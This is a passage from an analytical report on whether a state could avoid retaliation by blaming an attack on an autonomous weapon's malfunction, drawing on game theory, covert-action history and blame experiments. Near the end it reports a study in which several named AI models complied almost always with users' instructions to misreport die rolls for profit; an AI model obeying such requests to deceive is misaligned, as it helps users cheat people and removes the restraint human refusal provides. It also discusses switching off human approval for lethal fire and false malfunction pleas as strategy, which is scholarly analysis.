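| 75% | 55 retaliations, 5 of them mistaken | No retaliation |
| 25% | 55 retaliations, 5 of them mistaken | 100 retaliations, 50 of them mistaken |

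Frequent malfunctions stop a cautious B from retaliating at all, but they make a B with a low threshold attack an innocent A ten times as often. B can have a threshold of 25 per cent without being reckless. If the sinking might be the start of an attack that would destroy B's fleet in harbour, the benefit of striking at once could be 9 instead of 1, which would lower the threshold, c / (b + c), from 3 / 4 to 3 / 12.

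If A's boat fires because of a malfunction and B responds by raiding one of A's naval bases, the crisis can involve two kinds of unintended escalation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, distinguish accidental escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses the other side's red line. The boat firing by itself is accidental escalation. B's raid is deliberate, but it is inadvertent escalation if B considers it a measured reply and A sees it as the start of a war. Better software might have prevented the shot, but preventing the raid would require better information or judgment in B's government.

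Horowitz and colleagues knew of no war that had started by accident, and wrote that accidents had often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. That record supports the view that governments can tolerate doubt about the cause of an incident. However, it comes mostly from forces that people operated directly, and nuclear-armed states had spent heavily on keeping accidents from escalating.

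### Seeing a plan in an accident

B's leaders may also misjudge P. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, more centralized and better coordinated than they are. When another state's action hurts them, they tend to think the harm was intended. They know that bargaining, misunderstandings and disobeyed instructions shape their own government's policies, but they see only the policies that the other government ends up with.

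One of his examples is the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s, when both countries' agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. A's boat could raise suspicion in the same way. A's ministers might assume that it did what its programmers intended and conclude that B's patrol must have provoked it, in which case they would not claim a malfunction even if they were being honest.

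Jervis developed the argument in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes the book's claim that most people are "slow to perceive accidents, unintended consequences, coincidences" and see plans and conspiracies instead. A moderate bias of this kind could change B's decision. If the evidence puts the chance of an order at 50 per cent, but B's officials treat malfunctions as only a quarter as likely as they are, they will put the chance of an order at 80 per cent, which is above B's threshold.

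Jervis did not think leaders should always correct for this tendency. Unnecessary tension may do them less harm than trusting an enemy, and in that case a low threshold is reasonable. He also gave examples of ambiguous evidence that made governments too calm. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships on their way to invade Norway, but they expected a breakout into the Atlantic, and the ships' initial course fitted both plans. His historical cases show that leaders make both mistakes, but he didn't count how often they judged correctly. Accidents that everyone recognized as accidents are also less likely to attract historians. Twenty years later, in *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) still thought wars and misperceptions were too varied for any definitive conclusion about how one affects the other.

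### Too little time to explain

A true claim of malfunction may take longer to make than a false one. An honest A can't say that the boat malfunctioned until its navy has recovered the boat, read the engagement records and made sure that no officer ordered the sinking. A government that did order the sinking can write its statement the day before. B may therefore have to decide how to respond before an honest A can explain what happened.

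How much this matters depends on what B loses by waiting. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In his view, an accident could lead governments into a full-scale war only if each believed that striking first brought a great advantage, and that the other believed it too. If neither side gains by striking an hour sooner, both can wait for better evidence. In an earlier paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling had examined whether two rational players could reason their way into an attack by each adding the other's fear to its own.

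He therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Bombers kept constantly in the air might have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but they would survive a surprise attack. Their owner could take time to check an ambiguous warning, and the enemy, knowing this, would have less reason to panic. By the same reasoning, B would be safer with its fleet spread across several harbours than with a faster warning system and the whole fleet in one harbour.

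Automation can take away the time to check what caused a shot. If B programs its escort boats to return fire within two seconds, it has in effect set its threshold near zero for every shot, and A's boats may fire back before anyone in either capital has heard about the first one. Horowitz and colleagues think that fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation, as could automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines. They also think that well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time in a crisis.

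Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) are more pessimistic. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they warn that AI-enabled hostile acts short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. They also suggest that states may be more willing to fight if fewer of their people would die. These are arguments about how crises might unfold, and neither paper measures the effect.

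### Suspicion that feeds on itself

B's raid would give A evidence that B is aggressive, and A's response would then strengthen B's belief that A ordered the sinking. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) modeled such spirals in *Cycles of Conflict* and found that they eventually end.

In the model, two groups take turns to act. Each player sees only a signal of what the previous player, from the other group, did towards it. A peaceful act looks hostile with probability m, but a hostile act never looks peaceful. With a small probability, h, the other group consists entirely of people who are always hostile. Everyone else prefers to answer peace with peace and hostility with hostility.

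If the first player to receive a signal sees hostility, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the other group is permanently hostile at

h / (h + (1 − h)m).

If this is above a cutoff, which plays the same part as B's retaliation threshold, the player acts with hostility towards the next player, who sees it and does the same. One misreading is enough to start this. But players do not know when the conflict began, and a player in round t has to consider that a misreading in any earlier round could have caused it. The probability that the other group is permanently hostile is then only

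h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − (1 − m)ᵗ)).

This shrinks as t grows, because a long conflict has had more opportunities to start by mistake. Eventually it falls below the cutoff, and somebody tries a peaceful act. If the other group is not permanently hostile, the spiral ends.

Suppose h and m are both 10 per cent and the payoffs put the cutoff at 25 per cent. Players who see a hostile signal in rounds 1 to 4 put the probability that the other group is permanently hostile at 53, 37, 29 and 24 per cent respectively, so the player in round 4 tries peace. Now suppose that misreadings are ten times rarer and the payoffs are the same. A hostile signal in round 1 then puts the probability at 92 per cent, and nobody who sees a hostile signal tries peace until round 28. Spirals start less often but can last much longer. If neither group is in fact permanently hostile, players start a hostile exchange in about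 14 per cent of rounds in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. Making misreadings much rarer therefore reduces conflict only slightly in this example, though other payoffs would give different results.

Spirals arise in the model only because players know so little about the past. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that a group that knew the other side had misread its peaceful act would try to correct the mistake. The model therefore fits ethnic groups that have inherited an old quarrel better than it fits two navies that know when the first boat sank. But B cannot correct the mistake for A without knowing there was one. A's engagement records could show B that the first shot was a malfunction, if B believed them.

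### Provocation by a third party

Acemoglu and Wolitzky add in a footnote that their mathematics would be the same if peaceful acts never looked hostile but each group contained a few extremists who were always hostile, such as provocateurs who gain from conflict. B would be in a similar position if a third state, C, took over one of A's boats and used it to sink B's patrol boat. A would have done nothing wrong, but B would have the same wreckage and radar tracks as if A had ordered the attack.

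C needs B to blame A, so it would do best to hijack one of A's boats that has a good safety record, at a time when B already expects an attack. If A's boats were known to malfunction, B might blame the sinking on a malfunction. Reliable boats therefore make provocation easier, though they also cause fewer accidental sinkings.

C's provocation fails if B thinks it likely enough that C was responsible. In the earlier example, allowing for operator error and outside interference reduced the probability that A gave the order to a third, far below B's threshold of 75 per cent. But if B's officials usually suspect C, A can order a sinking and blame hackers. Horowitz and colleagues expect that someone could hack uncrewed nuclear platforms, or that their owners could lose control of them, and that either could start an escalation. The people deciding whether to retaliate would then also have to decide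 whether the owner had lost control of a nuclear weapon.

### An explanation both sides can accept

The argument that uncertainty about the cause lowers the risk of escalation rests largely on an example from the Korean War. From late 1950 to the spring of 1953, an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel took part covertly in the air war, flying fighters and manning anti-aircraft guns. American intelligence soon detected them, but according to Lawfare, the US government kept their involvement secret until it declassified intelligence documents half a century later.

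In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson attributes this to a shared fear of escalation. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, the public might have demanded retaliation. Keeping quiet also let each government see that the other wanted a limited war. The political scientist John Schuessler, in a set of reviews of the book (Goddard, *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, 2020), writes that Carson's theory correctly explains both the outcome and the process in 12 of its 16 interventions.

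The American government had no doubt about who was flying, but it mattered that neither side acknowledged it. B's leaders could similarly be 91 per cent sure that A ordered the sinking and still say in public that they accept the malfunction plea. If voters believe the boat failed, B's leaders lose less popularity by holding back, so the benefit of retaliation, b, is smaller and the threshold is higher. The plea can therefore prevent a war even if it is false and B's leaders know it.

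Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, use "implausible deniability" for acts that are apparent but unacknowledged. They think many famous covert operations, including the Bay of Pigs landing, fit this description. In 1964 British officials separated "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's part, from "deniable" ones, in which the government could feasibly deny its part despite some evidence of it. A's plea resembles the deniable kind, because B knows whose boat fired. According to Cormac and Aldrich, the lack of acknowledgement helped defuse a potential crisis in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria.

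Nobody in these cases blamed a machine, so applying them to a malfunction plea is an inference. The reviewers also saw limits to Carson's argument:

- Dan Reiter noted that an intervention can stay covert only if it is fairly small. In 1950 China needed a massive force to rescue North Korea, and nobody could have hidden one.
- Schuessler thought that great powers fight in secret when they can afford to lose. He did not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.
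- Jessica Weeks pointed out that a leader who conceals a firm response may look weak, especially in a democracy, and will be in trouble if the concealment comes out.

Carson accepted that looking weak is a real disadvantage, but replied that leaders can combine a modest public response with a riskier hidden one, as President Lyndon Johnson did with open operations in Vietnam and covert ones in Laos. B could likewise accept A's plea, publicly send more patrols into the strait, and take less visible action against A's boats.

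Accepting a plea can also cause trouble later. Cormac and Aldrich warn that ambiguity lets a state make a series of small gains, each too minor to justify a war, and that the damage is done by the time its target is ready to respond. In the long run, they write, rumour and ambiguity could increase tension and make conflict more likely. This fits the formal models of cheating, in which A can profit from more attacks when B treats pleas more leniently. By accepting a false plea, B's leaders may avoid a war this year but face more sinkings over the next five years.

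Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, doubts that calculations of risk explain covert action at all. He argues that governments use it to serve the stories about threats that matter to the people who keep them in power. If he is right, B's response to an accident will depend partly on whether it fits the story that B's public already believes about A.

### Gaining from a lack of control

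Even before anything has gone wrong, A may want B to think that A cannot fully control its boats. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) discusses the idea behind this in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A threat to do something that might get out of hand is easier to believe than a threat to start a disastrous war on purpose, because deliberately starting that war would also ruin the state that made the threat.

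Suppose a clash would do 500 units of harm to each of A and B, and A wants B's patrols out of the strait. B will not believe that A would start a clash deliberately, because no night in the strait is worth 500 to A. But A can fill the strait with armed boats and switch off the step that requires a person to approve each shot, creating a 2 per cent chance each night that a boat starts a clash. Each side then faces an average loss of 10 a night. If controlling the strait is worth 15 a night to A and patrolling it is worth 6 to B, B will withdraw and A will stay. If a person approved every shot, the chance of a clash might be close to zero, and B would have no reason to leave. A therefore has a motive for breaking the approval rule and letting B find out.

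McDermott treats leaders' personalities as central to such contests. Chance gives one side leverage over the other because people differ in risk tolerance, emotional control and resilience. For example, B's prime minister might be more willing to lose a patrol boat than A's admirals assumed.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg questions whether crises easily slip out of control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* recounts his warning that talk of "great impersonal forces" comforts politicians who want to escape responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. An armed boat operating with its approval step switched off would be a more concrete thing for such politicians to blame.

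A would also struggle to use the threat and the malfunction plea together. If A has spent months letting B know that its boats might fire by themselves, B can reasonably treat a sinking as the result of a risk A chose to take, even if nobody chose that particular target. The tendency Jervis described also weakens the threat. If B's leaders think A's government controls everything its forces do, they will dismiss the talk of unreliable boats as a bluff and stay in the strait, which is when the boats are most dangerous.

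### When doubt restrains and when it inflames

Doubt about whether A ordered the attack is most likely to restrain B if B can wait without much risk. For that, B needs forces that would survive a second attack, and its boats must not return fire automatically, so that a person can hear A's explanation before anyone shoots again. If B fears losing its fleet by morning, it may strike even at a one-in-four chance that A ordered the attack, and more malfunctions would then lead to more mistaken strikes.

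The stakes and the number of deaths also matter. A government can accept a doubtful explanation more easily for a patrol boat lost in a minor dispute than for one lost on the eve of a feared invasion, and more easily still if the boat had no crew. If the country's television channels are showing survivors in the water, its leaders will find it harder to accept the explanation, even if they believe it.

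A's behaviour in the first hours could help B believe, or at least accept, A's plea of an accident. Schelling suggested that after an accident a government should immediately tell its rival that it knows it was an accident and ask the rival not to act until the situation is clearer. A could call B's navy within minutes, before it knows which part of the boat failed, and invite observers to watch its other boats return to port. B would still have to judge whether the call was sincere, but once A's boats were in port they could not sink anything.

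If both navies have gone on alert, the side that stands down first is exposed to attack, but staying on high alert makes false alarms and further accidents more likely. Schelling therefore wanted governments to be able to negotiate a simultaneous stand-down quickly, and to think beforehand about a timetable both could accept. For A and B, that would mean agreeing in peacetime which armed boats each side would withdraw, in what order and how far.

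## Experiments and surveys on who is blamed when a machine does harm

So far, this report has assumed that B's officials weigh evidence by Bayes' rule and punish according to costs and benefits, but real people may judge differently. Economists have paid volunteers to play games in which one player can hand a harmful decision to another person, a die or an algorithm, and the victim can punish. Psychologists and political scientists have asked survey respondents whom they blame when a drone or an armed robot kills a civilian.

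### Leaving the decision to a deputy or a die

Many of these games are versions of the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the others must accept the result. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) added ways to delegate and punish. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, sharing 20 points worth about $2.40 each. The dictator could either give everyone 5 points or keep 9, give a deputy 9 and leave 1 for each of two receivers. In the main version, with 144 students, the dictator could also leave the choice to the deputy. One receiver could then pay one point to take up to seven points from the other players.

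In another version, with 132 students, the deputy had no choice to make, but the dictator could leave the decision to a computerized die. Everyone knew the die would pick the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how many points receivers deducted, on average, after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator, who could have used the deputy | 4.27 | 0.75 |
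| The deputy | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator, who could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators who used a deputy avoided about 70 per cent of the punishment, and those who used the die avoided about a third. The die is closer to a machine, because it has no intentions and nobody can punish it. Avoiding a third of the punishment was enough to make rolling the die the most profitable choice. Dictators who rolled could expect to keep 5.07 points, against 4.82 for choosing the fair split and 4.36 for choosing the unfair one. If receivers had punished an unfair roll as harshly as an unfair choice, rolling would have earned about 4.4 points and the fair split would have earned the most.

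The threat of punishment also made dictators delegate more. When receivers could not punish, 17 per cent of dictators used the deputy, compared with 56 per cent when receivers could. It is less clear whether being able to delegate led to more unfair splits. When dictators could not delegate, 38 per cent chose the unfair split. When they had the die, 33 per cent chose the unfair split and 39 per cent rolled. Together, these choices would on average produce an unfair split in about 49 per cent of groups. With only 32 and 33 dictators in these versions, the increase could easily be due to chance.

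Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people punish a player according to how much that player's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, and that none of the responsibility is assigned to chance. By that standard, A would bear full responsibility for a sinking after switching off the approval step, even if this raised the risk only from 5 to 8 per cent. The receivers in the die version were more lenient and attributed part of the blame to chance.

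In a version with ten rounds and 96 students, dictators delegated to the deputy in 53 per cent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 per cent in the last five, and receivers did not become harsher. However, the players changed groups every round, so no receiver could gather evidence against a particular dictator over time. B, by contrast, faces the same A every season, and its suspicion can grow with each plea.

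The receivers also knew who had rolled the die and what the odds were, whereas B does not know whether anyone in A gave an order. An experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, came closer to B's situation. In this dictator game, chance sometimes imposed a bad split, and the recipient could not tell whether it had. Dictators tended to use that possibility as an excuse for choosing a bad split themselves, as A might use a known fault in its boats. But recipients in a dictator game cannot respond, so the experiment could not show whether the excuse would have protected dictators from punishment.

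### Relying on an algorithm that fails

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, replaced the die with an algorithm. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant then decided whether another person's bonus should depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was someone else in the room for 76 participants, and an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room for the other 73. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to 4 euros.

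When the algorithm got the answer wrong, participants who had relied on it received an average of 1.30 euros from the person they had let down, while those whose own answers were wrong received 0.85 euros. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, was 0.041. With a human delegate, the averages were 0.83 and 0.73 euros, and the p-value was 0.56. Feier and colleagues concluded that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

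Feier and colleagues' evidence for the comparison is weaker than this suggests. Relying on the algorithm was worth about 44 cents after a failure and relying on a person about 10 cents, but they tested each delegate separately and did not report a test of the difference. Their averages and p-values imply a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The failures were also genuine. Participants gained nothing when another person lost a bonus, so nobody had a motive to cause the harm and then blame the algorithm. Even after a failure, people on average gave a reward. The experiment therefore measures forgiveness for a real malfunction. It doesn't show how much of that forgiveness A's navy could get by falsely claiming a malfunction.

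Participants did not exploit the leniency either. In the algorithm group, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once the leniency becomes widely known.

Other experiments give less reason to expect leniency. Gogoll and Uhl had earlier found that impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, studied advice instead of delegation. Participants saw selfish players as more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but punished both equally. They punished selfish players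 less after selfish advice, and more after generous advice, than selfish players who had received no advice. By analogy, an officer in A who fired because a screen recommended it might be punished less than one who fired against its recommendation, but the same would be true if the recommendation had come from a person.

People who share a decision with a machine may also feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested this with 399 participants in Jena. A dictator could keep 12 euros and leave the recipient 2, or give everyone 10. Some dictators decided alone. Others had a partner, and the unfair split took effect only if both chose it. The partner was either a person or a computer that chose the unfair split as often as people had in an earlier session.

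On a scale from 0 to 100, dictators with a human partner felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Those with a computer partner felt 2 points less responsible than those with a human partner, with a margin of error from 9 points less to 4 points more. Guilt differed by only 1 point between dictators with human and computer partners, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. An earlier version of the paper, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility that does not appear in the 2018 version. Sharing the decision with a computer thus reduced dictators' sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person, and it had no clear effect on how many chose the unfair split.

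### Cheating through a machine

A much larger set of experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), found that people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants privately saw a die roll and reported the number. They earned one cent for each point they reported, over ten rolls, so reporting a 2 as a 6 gained them four cents. Other researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

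In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program report them. How they instructed the program made a large difference.

| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

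A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Writing "report a 6 whatever the roll" makes the lie hard to ignore, but turning a dial towards profit lets people seek more money without specifying how the machine should get it.

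A's officers could do something similar. An admiral who tells the boats to fire on B's patrols has plainly ordered an attack. Another might set the boats to maximize control of the strait, suspecting that they will attack B's patrols to do it. If a boat then sank a patrol boat, B's inspectors could read every engagement record and find no instruction to fire. The second admiral would still have set the machine up to do harm, which counts as an order, but proving it would require evidence of what the admiral expected.

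Köbis and colleagues also compared people with AI models as recipients of instructions. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine agent. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ significantly between human and machine agents. Another 975 people then acted as human agents and could earn a bonus for following their instructions.

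Both the people and the AI models nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, many of the people refused and reported honestly, although this cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent. Adding a warning against dishonesty reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions, but someone would have to write such a prohibition for every task. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may comply more or less often.

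Human reluctance helps restrain governments from ordering illegal attacks. Sailors may refuse to fire, or describe the order to a journalist ten years later. An armed boat that does whatever its software allows removes that restraint, unless its designers have built in a prohibition.

People in the die-roll studies cheated more through machines even though nobody could punish them. A smaller study also suggests a motive other than escaping punishment. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, from NYU's Engelberg Center, reports that about 35 per cent of people dividing $10 with a stranger had ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took longer, and that these people gave significantly less. People who already meant to give less may have been keener to use ChatGPT, but Köbis and colleagues found the same rise in cheating when participants had no choice about delegating, so self-selection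 cannot explain their result.

The evidence that machines encourage cheating is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce punishment. Of these experiments, only Bartling and Fischbacher's measured both the selfish choice and the punishment for it, and it used a die instead of a machine. Feier and colleagues measured punishment without giving participants a reason to cheat, and Köbis and colleagues did not include punishment. In the compliance condition, a government compares its gain from cheating with the added risk of punishment. The die-roll cheating studies suggest that discomfort at giving the order also restrains people, and that a machine can reduce this discomfort.

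### Blame for pilots, officers and robots

Surveys with military scenarios use stories about deaths instead of money. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, bases its scenario on a film about a drone strike. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike. The 720 respondents, recruited online and paid 35 cents each, judged whether the decision was wrong and how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

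Of those who judged the pilot, 26 per cent thought it was wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought it was wrong to launch. Of those who judged the two machines, 20 per cent thought it was wrong to cancel and 28 per cent thought it was wrong to launch. Ratings of blame differed in the same direction, but the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A second study, with 549 people, found a similar difference.

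Respondents expected the same conduct from machines as from humans, and in the later studies about four in five thought the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding. Malle and colleagues concluded that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, and so as more justified in carrying out an approved strike than in cancelling it. People seemed to regard the machine as more independent. A third study, with 556 people, supported this. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only at its first mention, the difference from the human pilot shrank and was no longer significant. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points out of 100 to 8.5, although this change narrowly missed significance.

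The word "autonomous" could therefore help A's press office, because it may lead listeners, before anyone has looked at the evidence, to think of the boat as separate from the admirals who sent it. But in the first study, 51 per cent of those who read about the drone and 29 per cent of those who read about the AI rejected the idea that a machine can be morally responsible. Malle and colleagues left these participants out of the analysis. Most of them had given the machine little or no blame, and the study did not ask whether they would blame its owner instead.

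*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public. The experiments varied control of a drone from fully human to fully machine. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Greater autonomy also lowered their trust in the operator but had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was.

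Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, did not find the same shift. In their third study, 282 internet users read about a raid in which a commanding officer ordered a technical operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot. The robot fired its machine gun and fatally wounded a girl, in circumstances that the story described as not fully clear. Half of the respondents read about a robot with better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and less human oversight. Respondents blamed this advanced robot more than the simpler one (3.5 versus 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). They blamed the officer equally with either robot (5.0). Blame for the operator was 4.7 with the advanced robot and 4.9 with the simpler one, a difference that could be due to chance.

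The two studies may be less contradictory than they seem. Zwald and colleagues' range of autonomy included full human control, in which the operator decides to fire. In both versions of Dawtry and Callan's study, the operator only deployed the robot that fired. Blame may decrease when a person stops making the decision, then change little as the machine becomes more capable. Dawtry and Callan's sample was also too small to detect a slight decrease reliably.

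The unclear circumstances in their story resemble the sinking of B's patrol boat. Respondents did not learn why the robot had fired, but they still put most of the blame on the people who had sent it. This suggests that doubt alone may not be enough for an officer to escape blame. But no version of the story established that the officer had ordered the shooting, so the study cannot show how much blame the doubt removed.

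Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a person and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, described accidents involving automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether person or machine. In the third study, more blame for one party meant less for the other.

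If that pattern held after the sinking, A could protect its officers by convincing people that the boat had broken its own rules. Dawtry and Callan found only weak evidence of such a trade-off. Respondents who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer slightly less, but making the robot more blameworthy did not reduce the officer's average blame score.

### How many mistakes people expect from autonomous weapons

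People will find it easier to believe that an autonomous weapon malfunctioned if they already expect such weapons to go wrong. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) found that Americans expect autonomous drones to make more mistakes than remote-controlled ones. They gave 300 people a story about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander could attack a suspected training camp with either type of drone. On average, respondents put the risk of misidentifying the target at 37 per cent for the remote-controlled drone and 55 per cent for the autonomous one.

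Suppose B's public similarly thinks A's boats malfunction 1.5 times as often as B's analysts do. If the analysts put the chance of an order at 50 per cent, as in the earlier figures, the public would put it at 40 per cent. A's plea would then have a modest advantage before A had offered any evidence. However, the survey asked about mistaking civilians for insurgents, which is only one way a weapon can fail.

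The main experiment, with 999 American adults in June 2022, used the same story to test what would make people accept an autonomous drone. When the story gave no risks, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When both drones had the same risk of misidentification, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled, which implies support of about 13 per cent. When the remote-controlled drone was slightly riskier, the odds rose a further tenfold, which implies about 60 per cent. Making the remote-controlled drone much riskier added little.

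Telling one group that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians had no such effect. Its preferences were about the same as those of the group that read only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths that an autonomous drone caused, and 55 per cent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Those who thought so were no more likely to oppose the drone. Voters may therefore accept a weapon that they realise makes blame harder to assign if they think it makes fewer mistakes, so a government that wants deniable weapons may meet little opposition at home for that reason.

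Most of these respondents were American, but Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of misidentification affected people in similar ways in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The questions were about whom people would attack with an autonomous weapon, so they don't show how people would judge an attack by one.

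### The owner's public and the victim's government

An American drone operator benefits when Americans blame the operator less, but the country whose citizens died may still blame the United States as much. People in the owner's country may want to know which officer, engineer or minister was at fault, while B's government wants to know whether A meant to sink the boat. Shifting blame from a junior officer to an admiral or a software company keeps it within A.

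Research on driverless cars shows how such a shift can work. Dawtry and Callan cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, who found that autonomy increased blame most for the vehicle's manufacturer and the government. If military audiences reason similarly, more autonomy could reduce the operator's blame while making the state look more responsible for having sent the weapon. Researchers who surveyed people only about the operator would record this as a fall in blame.

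The injured side is also likely to be more suspicious from the start than the people surveyed. Jervis expected governments to interpret other states' accidents as planned, and B's citizens will have heard about A's earlier provocations. Respondents in the studies by Malle, Dawtry and Callan, and Rosendorf read about forces hunting terrorists or insurgents, and in Rosendorf's story the respondents' own country had joined the mission. Most people in that position have more reason to excuse a mistake than B's citizens, who are watching survivors come ashore.

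People may also stay angry after a harm has been explained. Feier and colleagues discuss the "retribution gap", the philosopher John Danaher's term for the problem that arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but no suitable person is to blame. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection to her death. B's public could accept that a machine had fired by itself and still demand that their government attack something belonging to A.

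Domestic opinion can make A more or less careful with its boats. If voters excuse officers when a machine kills, A's leaders have less to fear at home from a sinking and less reason to keep their boats under control. But blaming the machine also reminds voters that their navy lets machines kill without approval. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI, from decision support to autonomous killing. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. If A blames its software, it could therefore face a scandal at home about the missing approval step, even if B is satisfied.

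The money games put the punisher in a position closer to B's. The receivers in Zurich and the people who lost a bonus in Germany were victims judging whoever had harmed them, and the receivers had to pay for punishing. They still showed some leniency when a die or an algorithm was involved. But they were strangers in a one-off game and had no history of rivalry with the people they judged.

### From small stakes to governments

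In the die version of the Zurich experiment, which used small sums, receivers punished the dictator only lightly for an unfair roll, even though they knew who had chosen to roll. Their leniency therefore did not depend on doubt about what had happened. If B's leaders share this tendency, A could benefit from claiming a malfunction, both because B would be less certain that there was an order and because A might seem less culpable even if B knows that A took the risk on purpose.

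The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A receiver paid about $2.40 to take seven points from someone who could not retaliate, whereas B's raid on a naval base could start a war. That risk should make B more cautious than the students in Zurich. But deterrence is B's main reason to punish, and receivers in the one-round games could not prevent any future harm by punishing. This difference should make B harsher than the students. The experiments don't show which difference would matter more.

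Individual receivers also differed widely from the average. When a dictator in the main version chose the unfair split directly, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from the dictator and 19 took nothing from anyone. A few people in a cabinet would decide B's response to a sinking, so it may depend on which kind of person is prime minister.

Governments also decide in groups. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite a review of 48 experiments, which found that groups generally deal with each other more competitively than individuals do. That is a reason to expect less forgiveness between A and B than between two students, although ministers meeting with intelligence officers and lawyers may notice evidence that one person would miss.

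The experiments may understate how well governments would use the opportunity. Feier and colleagues' participants did not anticipate the leniency, and the dictators in the ten-round game delegated more as they gained experience. A's navy has planners whose job is to anticipate such reactions. It also has far more to gain than the few cents that led most people in the die-roll study to turn the dial towards profit.

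### Testing the plea itself

These studies provide evidence about parts of the problem, such as leniency towards chance, blame for operators and expectations of error. None of them had respondents judge how their own country should react after a foreign government explained an attack as a malfunction, so they do not test whether that plea would change B's response.

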